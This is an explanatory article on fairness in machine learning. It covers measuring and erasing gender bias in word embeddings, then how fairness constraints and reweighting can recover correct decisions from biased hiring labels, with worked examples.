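A word vector, also called a word embedding, represents a word as a list of numbers, usually about 300. One can picture the list as an arrow in 300-dimensional space. Training adjusts the arrows until words that appear in similar contexts point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Developers have used word vectors in web search, translation and software that reads CVs.

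If "nurse" often appears near "she", "her" and "mother", its vector ends up close to those of other words that appear in similar contexts. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse". Writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid, so counting those two phrases would suggest that nurses are men. But the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", because training uses all the words around it.

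Differences between vectors carry meaning too. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic. With vectors trained on Google News, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same arithmetic answered "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" with "homemaker".

### Testing vectors as psychologists test people

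Psychologists measure unconscious associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Most people are quicker when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapts the test to word vectors and applies it to GloVe, a widely used set trained on 840 billion words of web text.

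Take the test that pairs male and female names with career and family words. Each name w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine with the career words − average cosine with the family words

The effect size is the average score of the male names minus that of the female names, divided by the standard deviation of all the names' scores. It cannot exceed 2. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the names between the two groups many times and count how often the difference between the averages is larger than the real one.

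| Association tested | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European-American names pleasant, African-American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with maths, female words with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

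Caliskan and colleagues reproduced the results of all eight human tests they tried, having picked tests with suitable word lists. The direction of the results matters, not their relative size, because the human figures come from reaction times and the word-vector figures come from similarities between words. A figure of 1.81 for word vectors against 0.72 for people therefore doesn't mean that web text is more than twice as biased as people.

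Across 50 occupations, the strength of the job title's association with female terms in the vectors had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. So the vectors contain a good deal of accurate information about the labour market, along with associations that don't correspond to any fact, such as the one between African-American names and unpleasantness.

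### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a correction that works on finished vectors, without retraining.

1. Find a gender direction. They took ten pairs such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, and computed the difference within each pair. The differences aren't parallel, partly because words have other uses ("man the station"). But one direction accounts for most of the variation among them. Call it g, an arrow of length 1.
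2. List the words that should keep their gender. Using dictionary definitions, they chose 218 words such as "queen" by hand, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 out of 3 million words and phrases. They treated all the rest as neutral.
3. Neutralise. For each neutral word, subtract the part of its vector that lies along g, then stretch the result back to length 1:
   w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖
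   Here w·g measures how far w points along g, and ‖ ‖ means length.
4. Equalise. For a chosen pair such as she–he, average the two vectors and remove the average's component along g, which leaves ν. The new vectors are ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g, mirror images on either side of neutral.

A two-dimensional example shows why the last step is necessary. Let the first number be the gender component, so that g = (1, 0), and suppose that "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), "she" is (0.8, 0.6) and "he" is (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine of "nurse" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 with "she" and 0.28 with "he".

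Neutralising "nurse" gives (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). Its cosine is now 0.6 with "she" and 0.8 with "he", so the bias has flipped towards "he", because the two pronouns also differ in their second number. Equalising fixes this. The pair's average is (0.1, 0.7), so ν is (0, 0.7), and the new vectors are about (0.71, 0.7) for "she" and (−0.71, 0.7) for "he". "Nurse" then has a cosine of 0.7 with both.

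To measure the effect, Bolukbasi and colleagues automatically generated the 150 best analogies to she–he and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. A majority considered 19% of the analogies stereotyped before the correction, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and 6% afterwards. The corrected vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", but still paired ovarian cancer with prostate cancer. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

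Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender also affects how close gender-neutral words are to each other. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. After their correction, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to "softball". But they had no reliable way to measure this indirect bias overall, and it turned out to be the weak point of their correction.

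### What the correction left behind

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the corrected vectors, using the gender direction only to measure how biased each word had been originally. They also tested a method by Zhao and colleagues that trains new vectors with most of the gender information in the last number of each vector, then drops that number.

One experiment used the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A standard algorithm split the words into two clusters by similarity alone, and the researchers checked how well the clusters matched the words' original bias. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested how well it predicted the original bias of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in both experiments.

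| Percentage correct | Bolukbasi: before | Bolukbasi: after | Zhao: ordinary vectors | Zhao: corrected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former bias | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier predicts former bias | 98.25 | 88.88 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined word vectors that had been debiased for gender. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Male names also remained associated with career words, and female names with family words.

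Removing the gender component leaves nearly all of the similarity between related words in place, because the cosine of two words is a sum over all 300 dimensions and gender contributes one term. Across 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute gender component of 0.08. For two typical occupations that lean toward the same gender, that term is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064.

Adding a third dimension to the example shows how a classifier exploits this. Let the three numbers stand for gender, care work and machinery.

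| Word | Before | After removing gender |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| caregiver | (0.5, 0.87, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| engineer | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |
| mechanic | (−0.5, 0, 0.87) | (0, 0, 1) |

After debiasing, "nurse", "engineer", "caregiver" and "mechanic" all have a gender component of zero. But a classifier trained to label "nurse" as formerly female-leaning and "engineer" as formerly male-leaning will also label "caregiver" and "mechanic" correctly, because care work is a proxy for gender. Gonen and Goldberg worry that the same thing could happen in a CV screener trained on biased hiring records.

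It's debatable how much of what remains should be called bias. "Nurse" ought to be close to "caregiver" because the jobs are alike, and Bolukbasi and colleagues meant to preserve such links. A perfect score on the clustering test would require vectors in which words from typically female and typically male fields mix freely, which would destroy some ordinary meaning. Gonen and Goldberg did establish that a zero along the gender direction is no evidence that a later model can't pick up gender.

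### Repeated projection and exact linear erasure

If removing one direction isn't enough, more can be removed. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to predict gender. It then removes the direction the classifier relies on and trains another classifier on what is left, repeating this until no new classifier beats guessing. Choosing directions this way works much better than choosing them by hand. After ten learned directions were removed, a linear classifier could identify a word's former bias 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after ten hand-picked directions were removed.

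After 35 rounds, accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, the clusters no longer matched gender, and Gonen and Goldberg's three name tests showed no significant association. But a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The neighbours of profession words had also changed little. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of formerly biased words around it fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

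Thirty-five rounds may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, got comparable protection against linear classifiers from a single projection based on group averages, and it disturbed the other words less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed why averages are the right target by proving that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, under any of the usual (convex) measures of error, if and only if every group has the same average vector. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A linear prediction is a weighted sum, so its average over a group depends only on the group's average vector. Under a convex measure, replacing each prediction with its group's average prediction never increases the expected error, and if the groups have equal average vectors,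 the result is a constant guess.

Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. For a vector x with overall average m, it computes

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − m).

Multiplying by W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the part correlated with the sensitive attribute, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the subtraction removes that part from the original data. The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to compute the averages and only approximately for new data.

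Researchers have tested both methods on a more practical task, predicting people's professions from a collection of nearly 400,000 online biographies covering 28 professions. The classifier works from vectors that BERT, a 2018 language model, produces for each biography. Bias is measured as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies members of each profession, combined over all professions. This applies equal opportunity to each profession in turn. LEACE cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the vectors LEACE had altered, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

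### Why erasing sex overall can leave it within each profession

A theorem in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) may explain the rebound. In a hypothetical set of biographies of nurses and surgeons, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A feature that is 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so a linear classifier can use it to guess sex.

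An eraser that has to equalise those averages has two options. It can delete the feature, and lose the profession with it. Or it can shift the values, for example by subtracting 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Both averages are then zero, but female nurses now have a value of 0.2 and male nurses 0.8. Anyone who knows that two people are nurses can tell from the feature which of them is the man. In general, if the feature averages m₁ for nurses and m₀ for surgeons regardless of sex, the gap between women and men is

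(m₁ − m₀) × (share of women who are nurses − share of men who are nurses).

This is zero only if the feature carries no information about profession or women and men choose nursing equally often. The conflict resembles the one between demographic parity and equalized odds when base rates differ. Erasing information about sex overall serves demographic parity, while the biography test measures something closer to equalized odds.

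He and colleagues also tested the theorem on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes. In all four image models, information about the erased attribute remained within groups. Their alternative erases the attribute separately within each group, which keeps more of the useful signal but leaves whatever one can guess about the attribute from the group itself. Ravfogel and colleagues had already done something similar by training each gender classifier on a single profession. The gap on the biographies fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, a larger drop than with LEACE.

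Removing information about a group lowers accuracy more when the group is more strongly associated with the label being predicted. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted whether tweets were happy or sad while removing signs of African-American English. When both dialects were equally common among the happy tweets, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, it fell from 84% to 67%.

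### Nonlinear erasure

A nonlinear classifier can still tell men from women when both groups have the same averages. Suppose that after erasure, one number is 0 for every woman and either −1 or +1, equally often, for men. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression, the standard linear method, can't use the number to tell them apart. But a nonlinear classifier can square it, which gives 0 for every woman and 1 for every man.

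One nonlinear classifier's failure to recover gender is also weak evidence that the information is gone. Ravfogel and colleagues found that another nonlinear method, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the vectors from which a small neural network recovered gender 85% of the time. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reliably block all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the data, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the attribute could be present in something like encrypted form.

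The problem was still largely open when Saillenfest and Lemberger (*Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, 2025) proposed matching the groups' whole distributions instead of just their averages. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, 2026) remove nonlinear dependence gradually, so they can track how much usefulness the vectors lose at each step. They found that vectors from more capable models lost less, because these models separate different kinds of information more cleanly.

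Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham report the best recent figures in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026). They train one network to compress a vector into a code, and a second to rebuild the vector from the code and the person's sex. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the code and sex. If the rebuilding is perfect and the dependence is zero, the code must contain everything in the original vector except sex. On the BERT biographies, classifiers then identified sex about 56% of the time, roughly chance, and profession about 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, classifiers identified profession at most 61% of the time with the method of Akbari and colleagues.

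That is a large improvement, but the proof assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of sex, and profession plainly isn't. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this and report that small departures from the assumption do only a little harm in simulation. They also warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

### Accurate facts about an unequal world

Many of these associations are true. Most nurses are women, and the correlation of 0.90 with employment figures suggests that the vectors reflect this kind of historical bias fairly accurately. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) objected to debiasing on these grounds in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier version of the association study. They called it "fairness through blindness" because it gives a program an incomplete picture of the world.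 A historian who wants to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work needs the associations that the correction removes. Ideas of what counts as prejudice also change over time and differ between cultures, so a correction built into the vectors may not suit later users. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues would rather leave the vectors unchanged and constrain how each application uses them.

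Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using the corrected vectors by default because applications can amplify a stereotype, though they concede that the original vectors may suit some special uses. They imagine a search for a university's computer science PhD students in which two students' web pages are identical except for the names "John" and "Mary". Vectors that place "John" nearer to computing than "Mary" would rank John's page higher. Even if more men than women study computer science, that statistic is irrelevant to the search because both pages already say that their owners study it.

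Translation is a harder case because the original sentence may not indicate a person's sex. Turkish, for example, uses one pronoun for "he" and "she". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found in 2016 that Google Translate rendered it as "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. It used "she" for about a quarter of the 50 occupations, and the word vectors almost perfectly predicted which pronoun it used. If a translator always picks the likelier sex, a profession that is 60% male becomes 100% male in English. More accurate vectors wouldn't prevent this, because the exaggeration comes from the rule that turns a probability into a single answer, as it did in the hiring model that accepted no women.

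## Simulated hiring data with biased labels: when a fairness constraint recovers the truth

It is hard to judge a correction when nobody knows the right answer. Word vectors have no correct version to compare them with, and police files leave out unrecorded crimes. A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher decides who is qualified, biases the labels in a known way, trains a model on the biased labels, and checks its decisions against the original labels. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyzed this setup mathematically, assuming unlimited data. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model trained on badly biased labels with a fairness constraint makes exactly the same decisions as the best model trained on the true labels.

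Fairness constraints reduce accuracy measured against the recorded labels, because they can only rule out models. But if prejudice has made those labels wrong, the constraints may rule out the model that reproduces that prejudice, and so improve accuracy measured against the correct labels.

### How the labels go wrong

The model has an advantaged group and a disadvantaged group, which makes up a share r of the population. Each group has a best rule for deciding whom to accept from the available features. The two rules may differ because different credentials may predict a good applicant in each group. If one rule suited everyone, a classifier could learn it from the advantaged group and ignore the biased labels. Blum and Stangl then make three assumptions.

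- Each rule accepts the same share p of its group.
- Each rule is wrong about the same share η of people, which is less than half.
- The mistakes fall evenly. Of the people a rule accepts, a share η are unqualified, and of the people it rejects, a share η are qualified.

Together these give the two groups equal base rates.

Bias affects only the disadvantaged group. Each qualified member has a probability β_POS of appearing in the data, and each unqualified member has a probability β_NEG. Each qualified member who appears has a probability ν of getting a negative label. These probabilities depend only on a person's group and qualification.

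Suppose an employer has files on 3,000 men and 1,000 women, so r is 1/4, and that p is 0.5 and η is 0.2. Nobody is missing from the files, but the managers gave half the qualified women a negative label, so ν is 0.5. "Strong" applicants are those the best rule accepts, and the rest are "weak".

| | Number | Truly qualified | Qualified on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong men | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
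| Weak men | 1,500 | 300 | 300 |
| Strong women | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Weak women | 500 | 100 | 50 |

Only 40% of the strong women have a positive label, so ordinary training produces a model that rejects every woman. This model has 250 mismatches with the women's recorded labels, compared with 350 for the right rule. Against the true labels, however, it makes 500 errors, compared with 200 for the right rule.

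### Why equal opportunity restores the right rule

An equal opportunity constraint on the records requires the model to accept the same share of positively labelled men and women. The right rule accepts 1,200 of the 1,500 men with positive labels and 200 of the 250 women with positive labels, which is 80% of each group. The managers removed half the positive labels from strong and weak women alike, so the share of positively labelled women the rule accepts stayed the same. Rejecting every woman gives 0% for women and 80% for men, so the constraint rules it out.

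Equal opportunity can recover the truth here, even though Wachter and colleagues call it bias-preserving. No model can copy these records exactly, since the features don't indicate which qualified women the managers turned down.

The rest of the proof shows that no other permitted rule fits the records better. A rule could reject some strong women and accept enough weak women to replace the lost positive labels. Four of every ten strong women have positive labels, compared with four of every 40 weak women. Rejecting ten strong women reduces the disagreements with the records by two, but accepting 40 weak women adds 32. Such swaps don't improve the fit among men either.

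The remaining possibility is to change the decisions for both groups together, for example by rejecting a tenth of the strong applicants of each sex. This removes 10 disagreements among the women and adds 90 among the men. Every further tenth has the same effect, so if rejecting the first tenth doesn't reduce the total number of disagreements, neither does rejecting everyone. The same reasoning applies to accepting weak applicants. It is therefore enough to compare the right rule with rejecting everyone and with accepting everyone.

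That comparison gives the conditions in Blum and Stangl's main theorem (Theorem 4.1). The constrained model is the right rule if both of these hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_POS(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_NEG] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_NEG − ηβ_POS(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The upper inequality means that the right rule fits the records better than rejecting everyone, and the lower one that it fits better than accepting everyone. In the example they come to

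0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (0.8 × 0 − 0.2) = 0.40

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 0) = 0.65.

Both are positive, so the constraint restores the right rule. The right rule disagrees with the records for 950 people, compared with 1,750 for a rule that rejects everyone and 2,250 for one that accepts everyone.

The constraint works here because the men's labels are unbiased, so rejecting qualified men adds errors on the training data. If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold however severe the bias. With a larger group, the constraint can backfire. Suppose that half the applicants were women and the managers had mislabelled 90% of the qualified women. The upper expression would be −0.12, and the constrained model would reject every applicant.

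### Other corrections in the same model

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which mislabelling distorts. The right rule accepts 300 of the 1,500 men with negative labels (20%) and 300 of the 750 women with negative labels (40%). Of those 300 women, 200 are qualified women whom the managers mislabelled, so they count as false positives. Because the two rates differ, equalized odds excludes the right rule.

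Suppose instead that the labels are accurate but 80% of the qualified women are missing from the files. The files then contain 80 qualified and 100 unqualified strong women, and 20 qualified and 400 unqualified weak women. Ordinary training again rejects every woman, because only 44% of the strong ones have a positive label. This time the right rule accepts 20% of the negatively labelled women, the same rate as for men, so equalized odds and equal opportunity both work. Demographic parity fails because the right rule accepts 180 of the 600 women, or 30%, compared with 50% of the men.

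Demographic parity has no trouble with mislabelled people if mislabelling is the only problem, although Blum and Stangl say that it has similar trouble with them. In the original example, nobody is missing and the right rule accepts exactly half of each sex. Moving both groups together adds the same error as before, so demographic parity restores the right rule too.

Reweighting is a simpler correction. The developer counts each positively labelled woman Z times, choosing Z so that women have the same ratio of positive to negative labels as men. For mislabelling, the formula is

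Z = [1 − q(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − q)],

where q is the share of men with positive labels. In the example, q is 0.5 and Z is 3. The strong women then count as 600 positives and 300 negatives, and the weak women as 150 positives and 450 negatives, so ordinary training accepts the strong ones and rejects the weak ones. The developer doesn't need to know ν in advance, because equal base rates allow them to work it out from the gap between men and women. Reweighting also works where the constraint made the model reject everybody, since it doesn't rely on the men outnumbering the women.

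Reweighting can fail when two biases offset each other in the rate of positive labels. Blum and Stangl give a case with η = 0 and p = 1/4, which could describe 1,200 women, of whom 300 are strong and qualified and 900 are weak and unqualified. Two thirds of the unqualified women are missing from the files, and the managers mislabelled half of the qualified women as unqualified. The files hold 600 women, 150 of them with positive labels. That is 25%, the same as for men, so Z is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. But only half of the strong women have positive labels, and with slightly more mislabelling the model would reject them all. Equal opportunity still restores the right rule in this case if the disadvantaged group is small enough.

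| Correction | Mislabelling only | Qualified people missing | Both biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works if the inequalities hold | Works if the inequalities hold | Works if the inequalities hold |
| Equalized odds | Fails | Works if the inequalities hold | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Works if the inequalities hold | Fails | Generally fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Can fail |

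### If the groups really differ

The theorem depends heavily on equal base rates. Blum and Stangl defend this assumption for some settings, such as offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Hiring records can't confirm the assumption, because fair managers choosing from a pool with fewer qualified women would have produced the same records. In that case the constraint would still make the model accept all 500 strong women, of whom only 200 would be qualified.

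Suppose next that the managers did mislabel half of the qualified women, but that the best rule accepts 50% of men and only 30% of women. With η still at 0.2, 240 of the 300 strong women are qualified, and so are 140 of the 700 weak ones. The best rule then accepts 80% of qualified men but only 63% of qualified women (240 of 380). It violates equal opportunity even on perfect labels, so the constraint excludes it.

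The constrained model accepts the 300 strong women, but it also lowers the men's rate to 63% by rejecting about 316 of the 1,500 strong men for reasons unrelated to merit. It misjudges 990 applicants in all, compared with 980 for ordinary training, which rejects every woman, and 800 for the right rule. The constraint redistributes the mistakes without reducing their number. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) studies when the most accurate rule already satisfies a criterion such as equal opportunity, a condition that does not hold here.

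The records can sometimes rule out an assumption. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) works out what data must look like if a given kind of bias acted on a world that was fair in a given sense. One of its examples has 63 men and 37 women.

| Degree | Men with positive labels | Women with positive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0% | 0% |
| Master's | 75% | 50% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 67% |
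| All | 71% | 27% |

If the percentages are exact, men and women can't be equally qualified overall with random mislabelling producing the gap. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and no man with a bachelor's degree does, so random errors can't have affected the men, and 71% of them are qualified. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so the managers mislabelled at most a third of the qualified women. This means at most 41% of women are qualified, compared with 71% of men.

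A different assumption fits the data perfectly. If men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be qualified, and the managers mislabelled a third of the qualified women, the figure for women at each degree level should be two thirds of the figure for men, and it is. The overall gap is wider because more than half of the women have only a bachelor's degree, compared with 16% of the men. The check is less helpful when an assumption passes. In another of Favier and colleagues' examples, equal base rates are consistent with the data, but the shared rate could be anywhere from one third to two thirds, so someone still has to decide how much bias there was.

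### Bias that isn't random

The proof also assumes that the managers' errors are unrelated to an applicant's features. Suppose most of the strong women have degrees from women's colleges, and the managers distrust those degrees. As a result, they mislabel three quarters of the qualified strong women as unqualified, but none of the qualified weak women. The records then contain 100 positive labels among the 500 strong women and 100 among the 500 weak women. The right rule accepts 50% of the positively labelled women and 80% of the positively labelled men, so it violates equal opportunity. Another fairness criterion wouldn't help, because strong and weak women now have the same rate of positive labels.

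Real bias often depends on features, as drug arrests in Oakland depended on the neighbourhood. *GFLC* (2025) proposes a graph-based method for correcting labels when the chance of an error depends on both a person's features and their true label.

Errors in the other direction cause problems for the constraint even when they are random. If the managers also give positive labels to some unqualified women, the right rule rejects many of them, so it accepts a smaller share of the women with positive labels. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, tested this on Adult, a set of American census records that researchers use to predict income. They reversed 30% of the women's labels at random, in both directions, and left the men's unchanged. A model with no constraint was 80% accurate for men and 92% for women. Requiring equal true positive rates harmed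 men more, although their labels were correct. Accuracy fell to 73% for men and 88% for women, and the false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%.

### People near the cutoff

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives another proof, which makes it easier to see how far the result extends. The proof treats a model as a cutoff on each applicant's true chance of being qualified. In the hiring example, mislabelling halves every woman's recorded chance. An ordinarily trained model accepts anyone whose recorded chance is above 50%, so in effect men need a true chance above 50% and women need one above 100%.

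The constraint lowers the cutoff for women and raises it for men. If the women's cutoff comes down to 50%, for example, the men's goes up to 60%. This is wrong in principle but harmless in the example, because every applicant's true chance is either 20% or 80%. The decisions are right as long as both cutoffs fall between those figures. Sharma and Deshpande show that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are both necessary and sufficient for this.

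True chances can vary from person to person, as long as none falls in the stretch around one half. Suppose that, for some δ below one half, everyone's true chance is either at most δ or at least 1 − δ. The same inequalities, with δ in place of η, then guarantee recovery, provided the right rule satisfies equal opportunity on the true labels. Equal base rates alone no longer ensure that it does, because certainty may vary more in one group than in the other.

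For data with no empty stretch, Sharma and Deshpande consider a rule that may leave undecided anyone whose chance is between δ and 1 − δ. If this rule satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides about, and the inequalities hold, the constrained model makes the same decisions about all of them. An employer could use the model for the clear cases and have someone review the rest. With a small δ, though, most applicants might need a review.

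Those results apply when a model can use any rule, but in practice developers choose from a limited family, such as rules based on a weighted sum of features. Sharma and Deshpande cover this case by assuming that the best rule in the family is robust, meaning that it remains the best after any distortion of people's chances up to a size ε. If mislabelling is the only bias, their conditions reduce to ε ≥ rν. In the hiring example, the rule would have to remain the best under distortions of up to 0.125, which nobody can check using the biased data alone.

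They also look at bias that builds up over several stages, such as a CV screen followed by an interview. The stages combine into one larger bias of the same form. If three stages each mislabel half of the remaining qualified women, only an eighth keep their positive labels, so ν is 0.875. With the other numbers from the example, the inequalities still hold, at 0.25 and about 0.69.

In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) studied scores that vary continuously, with no gaps. They proved that when qualified people in the disadvantaged group are randomly mislabelled as unqualified, a model constrained to satisfy equal opportunity or demographic parity on the biased data also satisfies it on the true data. But the cutoffs rise for both groups, so the employer treats men and women equally by the chosen standard while accepting too few of each.

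To test this, Liao and Naghizadeh used FICO credit scores, treating the repayment rates of white and Black borrowers as the truth and then lowering the recorded rates for Black borrowers. Even at fairly low levels of bias, a lender that maximised profit without a constraint would have excluded all Black borrowers. Each constraint they tried prevented that, and equal opportunity raised the cutoffs less than demographic parity. So in more realistic conditions, a constraint can undo much of the harm, but not all of it.

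The choice of fairness criterion depends on the kind of bias in the data. Liao and Naghizadeh found that if past managers gave positive labels to unqualified men, a model that met demographic parity on the biased data also met it on the true data, but a model that met equal opportunity generally didn't. If the labels were correct but the scores were biased, a model that met any of the criteria on the biased data generally failed to meet it on the true data.

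### Simulations with limited data

The theorem assumes unlimited data. To see how many examples a model needs in practice, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues used software they had built for damaging data in chosen ways (*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, 2022). They simulated groups with equal base rates, put 20% of people in the disadvantaged group, set η to 0.4 and deleted varying shares of that group's positive examples. They trained a simple model with seven adjustable numbers under equalized odds, a constraint that should correct this kind of bias.

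| Training examples | Average agreement with the right rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

With 300 examples and 90% of the positives deleted, agreement in the disadvantaged group was only about 64%. With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better than the constrained one whenever 20% or less of the positives were missing. An η of 0.4 is very noisy, and fewer examples would presumably be enough with cleaner data. Even so, an employer with a few hundred files and mild bias could easily make things worse by adding the constraint.

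Akpinar and colleagues then made the base rates unequal, using 30,000 training examples. When the best rule accepted 80% of the advantaged group and 50% of the disadvantaged group, the constrained model made the same decision as that rule for only 42% of the disadvantaged group, which is worse than random guessing. Agreement also fell when the two groups' labels contained different amounts of error. Equalized odds excludes the best rule in those conditions, and Akpinar and colleagues didn't test equal opportunity, so these results aren't evidence against the theorem.

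*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also found that mislabelling the disadvantaged group's positives harmed fairness considerably more than leaving members of that group out of the training data. It could be better to train without the group altogether than to use even mildly biased labels. This makes sense if one rule suits both groups, a case Blum and Stangl set aside as easy.

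Blum and Stangl proved that constraints on predictions can address systematic mislabelling if the errors are random and the base rates equal, so *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) goes too far in claiming that they cannot. The paper instead searches for the wrong labels by estimating how much each training example contributes to a model's mistakes on test examples and flagging the most influential ones as possibly wrong. The tests used handwritten digits and chest X-rays with deliberately altered labels. The method would work on real records only if the test labels were reliable. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) has the developer describe how the bias arose, using a network of probabilities, and trains the model to predict the labels as they were before the bias.

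### Recorded labels as the nearest distortion of the true ones

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, also use reweighting, but make different assumptions about how labels become biased. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, and that the people who assigned the recorded labels tried to be accurate but had some prejudice. The recorded labels are then as close to the true ones as that amount of prejudice allows, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

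Given this assumption, the true probability that person x has label y is proportional to

(recorded probability of y for x) × exp(λ c(x, y)).

The function c expresses the fairness criterion, and λ depends on how strong the prejudice was. For demographic parity, this means the prejudice multiplied the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Odds are the ratio of positive to negative labels, so a 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3.

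Weighting the training records can undo the distortion. Let k = exp(λ) for the disadvantaged group. Members with a positive label get a weight of k/(1 + k), members with a negative label get 1/(1 + k), and everyone else gets 1/2. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count for more than others. This difference doesn't matter with enough data and a flexible enough model.

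Since λ is unknown, an algorithm searches for it. It trains a model and measures how often the model accepts people from each group. If the rate for one group is too low, the algorithm raises that group's λ, recalculates the weights and trains again. It repeats this process a fixed number of times. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, c depends on the true labels, which nobody has, so Jiang and Nachum use an approximation based on the recorded labels.

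Their account of prejudice doesn't quite fit the hiring example, because no single factor corrects the odds for both strong and weak women. Restoring the strong women's chance from 40% to 80% multiplies their odds by 6, while restoring the weak women's from 10% to 20% multiplies theirs by 2.25. But a yes-or-no decision only requires the strong women's odds to end up above 1 and the weak women's below 1. Any factor between 1.5 and 9 achieves that, including Blum and Stangl's weight of 3. A slightly wrong theory of the bias can therefore still give the right decisions, although the probabilities behind them will be wrong.

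Jiang and Nachum compared their method with an unconstrained model, with adjusting a finished model's predictions, and with a standard way of adding constraints to training. They used five public datasets and four fairness criteria. Their method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons. The table gives the results for demographic parity, where a violation is a gap between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.

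| Dataset | Violation, unconstrained | Violation, reweighted | Error, unconstrained | Error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.035 | 0.006 | 9.4% | 9.6% |
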